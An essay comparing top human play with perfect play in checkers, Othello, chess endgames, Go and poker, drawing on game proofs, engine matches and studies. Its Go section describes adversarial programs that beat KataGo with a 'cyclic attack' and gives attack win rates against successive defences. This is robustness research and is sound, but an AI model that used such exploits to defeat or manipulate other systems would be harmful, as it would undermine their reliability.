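Checkers has too many positions to search every line to the end of the game, so the search has to stop early. Players must capture whenever they can, which removes pieces quickly, and most lines soon reach a position with ten pieces. The computer can look up the result there instead of searching further. With this shortcut, the forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps. One program tracked which positions still needed a result, and an average of 50 computers worked on them continuously in the final year.

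Black moves first in checkers and has seven legal moves. For one of them, the team examined all seven of White's replies and found that White's best result is a draw, so that first move leads to a draw. For each of the other six, the team needed to find only one reply that stops Black from winning. Solving 19 of the roughly 300 possible openings of three half-moves was enough to settle the game.

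Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. When the team compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, they found no errors in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis. People therefore already understood the most important lines of play very well when a computer confirmed them.

### Tinsley and Chinook

Tinsley was a mathematics professor in Florida who first won the world title in 1955 and never lost a match for it. Counts of the games he lost differ. Schaeffer's obituary, *Marion Tinsley* (1996), gives seven in the last 45 years of his life, out of thousands of tournament, exhibition and casual games. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) also gives seven, counting from 1948. The 2007 proof paper gives only three between 1950 and 1991, although the obituary's count implies five before his first title match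 against a computer. A University of Alberta biography records two losses in a 1947 match, which none of these counts includes. By any of these counts, Tinsley lost well under 1% of his games.

Part of the explanation is that most opponents were too afraid of Tinsley to try to win. Schaeffer writes that they played for a draw, and that Tinsley grew so bored that he once gave up the game for 12 years. He was delighted when a program took risks against him.

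The program was Chinook, which Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began building in 1989. In 1990 Tinsley beat it in a friendly match with one win and 13 draws. In the tenth game Schaeffer played Chinook's move on the board and Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was looking about 20 half-moves ahead and evaluated the position as in its favour, but it went on to lose. It would have had to look about 60 half-moves ahead to detect the mistake. By 1996, with a larger database and a deeper search, Schaeffer and Lake could prove that the move loses and that another would have drawn.

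Tinsley could not explain how he knew. Schaeffer attributes this to experience, since Tinsley had reportedly studied the game for eight hours a day when he was young and could recite games from the 1940s in full.

Tinsley and Chinook played a 39-game title match in London in 1992. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. In slides titled *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer recounts that Tinsley missed a win in game 7, then fell behind by losing games 8 and 14. He drew level when the Chinook team had to forfeit a game after a technical fault, as Alexis Madrigal's *How Checkers Was Solved* (2017) describes. The position was a draw at the time. By the Elo formula, the official score gives Tinsley a lead of about 18 points, or about nine if that game is counted as a draw.

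The 1994 rematch ended after six draws, when Tinsley withdrew because of stomach pains that turned out to be cancer. Chinook took the title and then tied a match with Don Lafferty, another leading player, with one win each and 18 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Over a period that included some of these games, Chinook lost one of 242 games against the world's strongest players.

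Tinsley died in 1995, so it was never settled whether he or Chinook was the better player. Schaeffer told Madrigal that he set out to solve checkers because people kept insisting Chinook could never have beaten Tinsley, since Tinsley was perfect. Schaeffer himself thought Tinsley was "only almost perfect".

### Checking the experts' analysis

Nobody seems to have published a check of all of Tinsley's games against the databases, but The Checker Maven's *The Legendary Tinsley* checks one in detail, from a title match against Walter Hellman that began with 24 draws. According to the site's original notes, which were based on an engine's analysis, Hellman's 13th move was a losing mistake and Tinsley then played "with unerring precision" to win.

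A suspicious reader contacted Ed Gilbert, who had a database of all positions with up to ten pieces. Gilbert found that the position after Hellman's 13th move was still a draw, and that the losing move came five moves later. Tinsley had kept playing in a drawn position until Hellman made a mistake, and the original annotators wrongly took this for a forced win.

At the 1994 US championship, Tinsley was trying to win a game that Chinook's database listed as a draw. The organisers accepted the database's result and ended the game.

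The best-known correction concerns a position that experts had studied for about a century and considered a win for White. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinook took less than a second to show it was a draw, because the result was already in its database. Such mistakes had little effect on results, since opponents had read the same books and believed the same things. Other endings are far too difficult for a player to work out at the board, such as a ten-piece position that takes 279 half-moves to win.

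### Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Takizawa proved in *Othello is Solved* (2023) that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, as expert players had predicted.

Othello has around 10²⁸ possible positions, about 20 million times as many as checkers, but a game can last at most 60 moves because each move fills a square. The proof did not need a database built backwards from the end. Takizawa used a modified version of Edax, one of the strongest Othello engines, to search from the middle of the game to the last move. The work had three stages:

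1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move, counting mirror images and rotations once, and had Edax estimate the result of each.
2. From these he chose 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.
3. To check those results, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which took a search of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

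Much of the computing time went to positions that Edax had already rated as clearly won or lost. Takizawa could not skip them, because an engine's confident evaluation is not a proof. The finished program never loses from the starting position, but Takizawa does not guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder.

Murakami lost all six games to Logistello 26 years before this proof, and Logistello was not a perfect player. A perfect player in his place would have scored at least three points out of six, while Murakami, the world champion, scored none. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is far from Tinsley's near-equality with Chinook.

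The scoring rules help to explain the difference. If the players fill the board, an Othello game is drawn only when each has exactly 32 discs. A player who makes a small mistake in an even position and ends up with 31 discs loses. In checkers, a player can be a piece behind or have an awkward position and still draw. Takizawa's proof indicates that in the Othello opening, any move outside a small set loses by force against the program.

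### Chess endgames

Chess tablebases work like the checkers database and are strong solutions for the positions they cover. The seven-piece tablebases take up 140 terabytes, according to *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (Mhalla and Prost, 2018). Even the early tablebases, with only four or five pieces, embarrassed strong players.

Chess books described queen against rook, with no pawns on the board, as a routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a complete database of this ending and invited Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, to play the queen's side against it. The starting position was a win in 31 moves with perfect play. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare, but he still failed to win in time. The database used defences that human players rarely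 did, such as moving the rook far from its king.

Browne, a grandmaster, studied the four-piece ending and tried again from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move, the last one allowed.

Experts were wrong about the result of the ending of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position for the knight that later writers accepted as a draw for more than a century. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops can eventually break it up, and that they win from nearly every starting position. The longest wins take 66 moves, more than the 50-move rule allows. The international chess federation allowed extra moves in some endings for a few years, then went back to 50. Some positions that are won in theory are therefore draws under tournament rules.

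These endings are harder for people than holding a typical draw because the stronger side has to make progress. A player with a queen against a rook can go 50 moves without giving away the theoretical win and still get no closer to it.

### Perfect results without perfect knowledge

Tinsley achieved the perfect result in nearly all of his games, though he was far from knowing all of perfect play. He could do this because checkers positions often have several moves that keep the draw, and his opponents rarely punished him when he chose one that didn't.

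Suppose a player makes 30 moves in a game, and each has a 1% chance of turning a draw into a loss. A perfect opponent would punish every such mistake and win about 26% of the games. An opponent who punishes only one mistake in 20 would win about 1.5%. The player is equally good in both cases, but the second record looks almost perfect.

Tinsley's record fits this pattern. Before the London match, he had lost about five of the thousands of games he had played against people over four decades. In his three matches with Chinook he lost two games out of 59, or about 3%, more than ten times his rate against people. Two losses are very few to base a rate on, and Tinsley was in his sixties. But Chinook was not perfect in those years, so a perfect opponent would probably have beaten him somewhat more often.

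Even so, the gap measured in results could be small. Tinsley is unlikely to have been hundreds of Elo points below the ceiling, given that he drew 52 of 59 games with a program that almost nobody else could beat.

Chinook's programmers also found that some draws are harder for a human opponent to hold than others. Most programs of the time gave every drawn position a value of zero. Schaeffer and Lake report that Chinook instead gave draws values between +1/3 and −1/12 of a checker, depending on how difficult they were for the opponent, and that this turned several drawn games into wins. In a 1994 match against Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, Chinook won three games and drew nine. In each of the three wins, Chinook had already announced a draw, but Oldbury then missed the few moves that would have kept it.

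### Why solved games may be misleading

The games that researchers have solved are the easier ones. Schaeffer and Lake distinguish between the number of positions in a game and the difficulty of choosing the right move. In their example, a trivial version of Go in which the first player to place 181 stones wins has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions but requires no thought. The games solved before checkers all had few positions, easy decisions or both. Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time.

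A game that is easy to solve can still be hard to play well. Mhalla and Prost used mostly ordinary laptops to show that Gardner's minichess, which has a 5×5 board and about 9 × 10¹⁸ legal positions, is a draw. Their proof is short enough for a person to check because the pawns block each other almost immediately, so most departures from the main line are quickly decided. Yet in correspondence games between people, White won 40%, Black won 28%, and only 32% were draws. Because perfect play leads to a draw, the loser must have made at least one losing mistake in each of the other 68%.

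These correspondence players had far less experience to draw on than checkers players did. By Tinsley's time, checkers players had been publishing opening analysis for decades, and he had spent much of his life studying it. The rules never changed, both players could see the whole board, and every game ended with a clear result that showed whether something had gone wrong. Few tasks outside games give people so much practice with such reliable feedback.

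Checkers also differs from many other tasks in that small errors need not change the result. A player who has a slightly worse position for 40 moves and then draws gets the same half point as one who drew with perfect play, whereas a company that pays slightly too much for each of 40 purchases loses money on all of them. In tasks where every small error makes the result worse, someone with Tinsley's skill could be much further below the ceiling than his checkers results suggest.

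## Go professionals' estimates of their distance from perfect play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Whoever has more points at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets compensation points, which normally include a half point so that games almost never end in a draw. A player who is slightly behind therefore cannot hold on for a draw, as Tinsley could in checkers, and a few small errors can lose the game.

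Go players measure differences in strength in stones. The weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board, and the number that gives both players an equal chance of winning is the distance between them. This scale still works when one player loses every game played without a handicap. Someone who always loses such games to two different opponents might need two stones against one of them and four against the other.

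### Guesses before 2016

Go players have long wondered how many handicap stones a top professional would need against God, meaning a perfect player. The figures that circulated were three or four, but they are secondhand. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a forum discussion on the site Sensei's Library, quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* as saying that "most estimates place God three ranks above top professionals", where one rank usually corresponds to one stone. Wilcox adds that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life against God without four stones. That professional may have thought three stones or fewer would make an even game, since someone betting his life would want to be nearly certain of winning. The quotation gives no names or dates, so it is weak evidence of what leading players believed.

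BobMyers estimated that a perfect player would be 4.5 stones stronger than an ordinary professional. He argued that professionals reviewing a game often find a move that would have won it for the loser. If they can do this for half of all lost games, a player as good as the reviewers would win 75% of games against an ordinary professional. He assumed that a player one stone stronger wins 67% of even games and a player two stones stronger wins 83%, which makes the reviewers about 1.5 stones stronger. He then guessed that a perfect player's lead is three times as large. Another player, DaveSigaty, objected that reviews usually find improvements rather than clear wins, and that the winner had made mistakes too.

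Professionals who accepted the estimate that they were three stones below perfect play could expect to lose nearly every even game against a perfect player. *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI* (jlt, 2022) reports a forum estimate that playing Black without giving compensation points is worth 150 Elo, which makes a two-stone handicap worth about 450. Each further stone adds 300, so three stones are worth about 750. By the Elo formula, a professional that far below perfect play would win about one even game in 76.

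### AlphaGo and the match at two stones

For years the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that experts in computer games thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Around the start of 2017 a stronger version called Master won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without losing any. Later that year AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

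An unbroken run of wins gives only a lower limit on the gap in strength. If Master had been 450 Elo above its opponents, its expected score would have been 0.93 per game, and it would have had only about a 1.3% chance of winning 60 in a row. So its lead was probably more than two stones, at least in fast games.

Handicap games are a more direct test. In July 2026 South Korea's Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones in a three-game match against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

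Shin Jinseo lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. His win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to the Korean press report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals, and most people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for Shin.

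*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, puts Black's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. If the lead was the same in the second game, Shin Jinseo gave back about 14 points in that game and 7 in the third. Seven points over his 110 or so moves is about a sixteenth of a point per move, yet he would probably have lost without the handicap stones. He gave up some points on purpose to avoid fights. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled part of the board before KataGo could complicate the position.

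Two stones is a low estimate of how far professionals are from perfect play, because KataGo itself does not play perfectly. Shin Jinseo is also stronger than any other human player, and he had far more time than KataGo. KataGo learned mostly from games between equals, so it was not specialised for beating a weaker opponent from a bad position, unlike the versions of Leela that play chess at material odds.

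### How professionals changed after 2016

Professionals could soon study with strong engines, and researchers could use them to grade human moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves, drawn from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. Each score compares KataGo's estimate of the winning chances after its own best move with its estimate after the professional's move. A move that doesn't lower the chance of winning scores 100, and a move that lowers it by three percentage points scores 97.

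The quality of professional play was almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The average gain was 0.60 percentage points of win probability per move, excluding the first move in each game to create a previously unrecorded sequence. If such gains simply add up over a player's first 30 moves, a professional from after 2016 would finish the opening with a chance of winning about 18 percentage points higher than that of an equally talented one from before. This rough estimate depends on KataGo's evaluation of the position.

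The gain was 0.52 points larger for novel moves. Before 2016 a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, but afterwards only about 0.09 points worse. Professionals also left known sequences earlier in the game than expected from the previous trend.

Memorising the engines' moves does not explain the whole improvement in professionals' play. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had already reached a new sequence by move 21.

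The study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, and KataGo may favour the style of people who learned from similar programs. But the timing is hard to explain without engines. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, also found that moves improved after engines became available, especially early in the game.

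The openings changed a great deal. Go players had spent centuries refining standard corner patterns meant to leave both sides equally well off. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The five most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly went out of use. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before, and its share rose to 18.7% soon after the first strong engine became public. By KataGo-style estimates of winning chances, the new patterns were fairer to both players than the old ones.

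The top professionals changed most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players learned more because engines do not explain their moves, and working out the reasons takes great skill.

Studying engines has helped less with the middle of the game, where every position is new. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on each other. Professionals now leave more areas unsettled at once than they did before 2016, though the change began around 2008, when programs were much weaker. In close games, professionals' error rate still climbs steadily through the late middlegame, while engines' error rate seems to stay low.

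### Weak programs that beat strong engines

Engines are much stronger than people, but they have faults that people do not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. The programs play Go badly, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat them easily.

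The most effective method is the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a large part of its position at once. Human experts can learn the attack and use it to win without a computer's help. The attack also works against other strong engines, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

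Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already added examples of the cyclic attack to its training, and the new versions reliably beat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against these versions. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. The table gives the results by the number of positions the engine searched per move; KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions.

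| Engine under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

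The defences helped, since attackers needed more training and some did worse when the engine searched more deeply. But the attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing used to train its opponent. A third defence, which used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, also failed to stop cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because an engine that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge such rings correctly.

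These results rule out estimating the ceiling in Go the way Kenneth Regan did for chess, by assuming that Stockfish has an expected score of at least 0.25 against every possible opponent. The undefended KataGo scored about 0.03 against a program that amateurs can beat, so its strength against people does not limit how well another player could score against it.

The attackers' wins against KataGo do not show how many handicap stones a perfect player could give it. The attackers steer towards unusual positions, often by making bad moves, and a perfect player might never do that. Amateurs beat the attackers, the attackers beat KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so no single scale of strength can describe all three.

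### How wrong the professionals were

Professionals' old guesses that they were three or four stones from perfect play have held up fairly well. Shin Jinseo, the best human player, needed about two stones against KataGo with a large advantage in time. Professionals before 2016 were probably weaker than he is now, and perfect play is stronger than KataGo, so their true distance was probably more than two stones. Three is possible, but four or five seems at least as likely. If it was four or five, they underestimated the distance, but only by a stone or two.

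Go professionals were more wrong about which of their own moves were good than about their distance from perfect play. For decades they used corner patterns that they believed gave both sides an equal result, then abandoned many of them within a few years of seeing an engine's evaluations.

Go professionals' record before 2016 would also have wrongly suggested that they had reached a ceiling, because full-time players had competed for large prizes for 66 years with little improvement in their opening play. They then improved quickly because they had something better to learn from, although their memory and speed of thought had presumably not changed. Professionals had apparently suspected all along that they were several stones short of perfect play, but they did not know which moves to change.

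## Skill and chance in poker

A poker player can make every decision correctly and still lose, because the cards are dealt at random and opponents' cards are hidden. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up over four rounds of betting. A player who will not match a bet must fold, giving up the hand and any money they have already put in the pot.

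In every hand, one player has to put in a fixed amount called the big blind, which players also use as a unit of profit. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). That averages a twentieth of a big blind per hand, while single pots are often worth dozens of big blinds.

### A strategy that nobody can beat

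Suppose one round of betting is left and the pot holds $100. Ann has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. Bob's hand is in between, and he can't tell which hand Ann has. She can bet $100 or check, which means not betting. If she bets, Bob can call by matching the bet, or fold.

If Ann bets only with the unbeatable hand, Bob can fold every time, and she wins the $100 pot half the time, for an average of $50. If she always bets, Bob can always call. She then wins $200 half the time and loses $100 half the time, which again averages $50. But if she bluffs with exactly half of her worthless hands, she averages $75 whatever Bob does:

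- if Bob always folds, she wins $100 in three quarters of the hands, for an average of $75;
- if Bob always calls, she wins $200 in half of the hands and loses $100 in a quarter of them, which also averages $75.

Bob can hold her to $75 by calling half the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Ann gets more than half the pot only because her position is better. If they swap places after each hand, each averages $50, so equilibrium play guarantees Ann an even result and no more. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in any two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats.

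An equilibrium player can still profit, but only from certain mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish frequency mistakes from expected-value mistakes. Bob makes a frequency mistake if he always folds, because folding is sometimes right but he does it too often. This mistake costs him nothing while Ann sticks to the equilibrium. To profit from it, she would have to bluff every time, which would earn her $100 per hand until Bob noticed and started calling, after which she would earn only $50. An expected-value mistake is an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses money even against an equilibrium player, such as folding an unbeatable hand. Real poker has so many situations that people make many mistakes of this kind.

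### The solution of limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet and limit the number of raises. In 2015, it became the first nontrivial game with hidden information that people play competitively to be solved. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the solution in full.

The program Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it calculated how much better every other action would have done against its opponent's current strategy. It added up these differences, called regrets, over all rounds of self-play and chose actions with a large positive regret more often. In a two-player game, this process moves towards an equilibrium. The game has about 14 trillion decision points even after duplicates are removed, and the program went through all of them 1,579 times,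 which took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

The result is an approximate equilibrium. A perfect opponent who knew the whole strategy could beat it by an average of 0.0986 big blinds per 100 hands. To decide whether this was close enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a mistake. After those 61 million hands, Cepheus would still have a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead, so they call the game "essentially" solved. They also proved that the dealer, who acts last in most rounds, has an advantage of about 9 big blinds per 100 hands.

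The solution confirmed some of human players' beliefs and contradicted others. Most experts thought the dealer should not open by just calling, and Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time. But some strong players liked to make the last permitted raise in the first round with many hands, while Cepheus, as dealer, almost never does, even with two aces.

Nobody has measured exactly how far the best limit players were from perfect play, but results from an older program, Polaris, allow a rough estimate. Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007, and an improved version narrowly won one in 2008. Cepheus later beat these two versions by 2.6 and 2.2 big blinds per 100 hands. If the professionals were about as good as Polaris, they would have lost to Cepheus's near-perfect play at a similar rate, which is about half the rate at which a professional hopes to beat a weaker opponent.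 People make different mistakes from programs, so the real figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

An opponent designed to exploit the 2008 version of Polaris could win up to 23.5 big blinds per 100 hands from it, more than ten times as much as Cepheus won. As in Go, a player can do well against near-perfect play and still have large weaknesses that a specialised opponent could exploit.

Ordinary players are much further from the ceiling. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and divided them into fifths by their results in half of their hands. They then measured each fifth's results in the other half, so that luck in the hands used for ranking would not be mistaken for skill. The best fifth lost 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands and the worst fifth lost 22.5.

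### How many hands it takes to see an edge

Take a professional who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands on average, with a standard deviation of 90 big blinds per 100 hands. After *n* blocks of 100 hands, the standard error of the player's average win rate is 90/√*n*. By the usual 5% test, a result counts as more than chance if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the professional needs

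5 = 1.96 × 90/√*n*, which gives *n* = (1.96 × 90/5)² ≈ 1,245

This is about 124,000 hands, or 620 hours at 200 hands an hour. Even then, the professional has about a 50% chance of passing the test, because half of players with this edge will have worse than average luck. For an 80% chance, the professional needs about 254,000 hands.

Researchers can reduce this number by removing some of the luck. One way is to deal the same cards twice with the players' positions reversed. Another is a statistical method called AIVAT, which works if one of the players is a program whose strategy the researchers know. It corrects the result for luck in the cards and in the program's random choices, and averages over all the hands the program could have held. The corrections are zero on average, so they do not favour either side. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about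 a third. In the example above, that would reduce the number of hands to about 14,000.

### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, so it has far too many decision points to solve as Cepheus solved limit hold'em. In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of the two-player version against four professionals who specialised in it. Its predecessor had lost a similar match in 2015, and betting sites put the odds against Libratus at 4 to 1 or more (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). The organisers paired the professionals and gave each one the cards that Libratus held against the other.

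Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of its four opponents individually. They give a p-value of 0.0002, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the win, but an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would not have been distinguishable from luck in the same match.

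Libratus computed a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. When a hand reached its later rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. The professionals worked together each evening to find weaknesses in its play. But Libratus recorded the unusual bet sizes they used and computed better responses to three of them each night, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' habits, so most of its profit probably came from mistakes that lowered the expected winnings of some of the best players in the world.

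The ceiling is harder to define with six players. If each player works out an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium, and playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will not lose. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat people in practice. Their program Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days at tables with five professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. After the AIVAT correction, it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

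The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. The first experiment's p-value was 0.028, but this comes from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better. A two-sided test would give about 0.055. The second experiment also favored Pluribus, so it was probably the stronger player, but the size of its edge is uncertain. Facebook AI, where Brown also worked, estimated that with a big blind of $100, an edge of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands would be worth about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour.

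Libratus's margin suggests that the best players had much more room to improve in no-limit hold'em than in limit. A player who loses 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands to one opponent could lose at least that much to the best possible opponent. Professionals were therefore not close to the ceiling, despite the large amount of luck in each hand. That luck may have made their mistakes harder to notice, because players often win after a bad call and lose after a good one.

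### Language models as poker players

Language models are much worse at poker than these specialised programs, but they are improving quickly. Provost and colleagues had several of them each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to the equilibrium. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. It once mistook three fives among the shared cards for five of a kind. The best model in the March 2026 results, GPT-5.3 with its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. It still misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands.

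The raw scores in this test made both models appear to be beating a far better program. GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands ahead by 29 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead by 21. After AIVAT corrected for luck, GPT-5.4 had lost 18 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 20.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) reduced language models' losses by using rules written by experienced human players. Ordinary software identifies the strength of the hand, the bets so far and other features of the situation, then gives the model only the relevant rules. The model chooses among a few reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI instead of 13.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 instead of 20.4. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, had lost 19.4 to the same opponent.

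These losses are smaller than the professionals' losses to Libratus, but the opponents were different, so the comparison does not prove that the models now play better than professionals. GTO Wizard AI also does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not punish frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues think language models make many of these because they tend to play the same hand the same way every time. Before the shared cards appear, for instance, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold.

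The type of opponent also mattered in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), which tested older models. An equilibrium program beat all the models, but GPT-4o beat two of the three programs that had learned by other methods.

### Skill in tournaments and ratings

US courts have often had to decide whether poker is a game of skill or chance, because the answer can determine whether it is legal to play for money. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker, which had more than 32,000 entrants. Before looking at the results, they classified 720 players as highly skilled because they had won one of these tournaments before, appeared in published rankings, or had been among the top earners of 2009.

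The skilled players made an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, or more than $1,200 per tournament. Everyone else lost 15.6%, or more than $400. The venue kept about 7.5% of the fees, so an average player would expect to lose a little. One very large tournament, the Main Event, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the skilled players made 9.8% and everyone else lost 13.8%.

About 90% of entrants in a tournament win no prize money. The skilled players were only 12% more likely than average to win some, so they still won nothing nearly nine times out of ten. Their higher returns came from doing slightly better across many tournaments and from sometimes winning one of the few very large prizes. Levitt and Miles cover only one year, and a few such prizes can change the averages a lot. But *Beyond Chance* (2015) describes an earlier study by Croson, Fishman and Pope that also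 found lasting differences between players, about as large among leading poker players as among leading golfers.

The economists Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* (2020). They calculated Elo ratings for players of many two-player games and compared how widely the ratings were spread in each game. If luck decides most games, nobody can win much more than half of them, so the ratings stay close together. Their benchmark was chess with half the results replaced by coin flips. Poker ratings were less spread out than the ratings in this benchmark, so they classed poker as mainly a game of chance. Poker involved about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided 75% of the results.

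Under the Elo formula, a chess player who scores 0.9 against some opponent has a rating lead of about 380 points. If coin flips decide three quarters of the games, the expected score falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the lead shrinks to about 70 points. But in a match of about 40 such games, the stronger player again has about a 90% chance of winning more than half. Whether a game is mainly skill or chance thus depends on how much play counts as one game. As in chess, the ratings do not measure how far the players are from the ceiling.

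### One hand and a million hands

Chance limits how often even a perfect player can win a single hand. Two aces are the best starting cards, but if both players put in all their chips before the shared cards appear, the aces still lose to a random hand about 15% of the time. Greater intelligence cannot lower that rate without information about the cards to come.

The limit on long-run profit is much looser. For the professional with an edge of 5 and a standard deviation of 90, the expected profit grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root:

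| Hands played | Expected profit (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 285 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,846 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 | More than 99.999% |

Casinos make money the same way, and so do investors who spread their money over many small bets. But the professional has to survive bad runs. Under a standard approximation, the chance of ever losing a starting sum of *B* big blinds is e^(−2 × 5 × *B*/90²), so the professional needs about 2,400 big blinds to keep this chance below 5%. The professional also needs opponents who keep playing and keep making mistakes, because the edge disappears against someone who plays the equilibrium.

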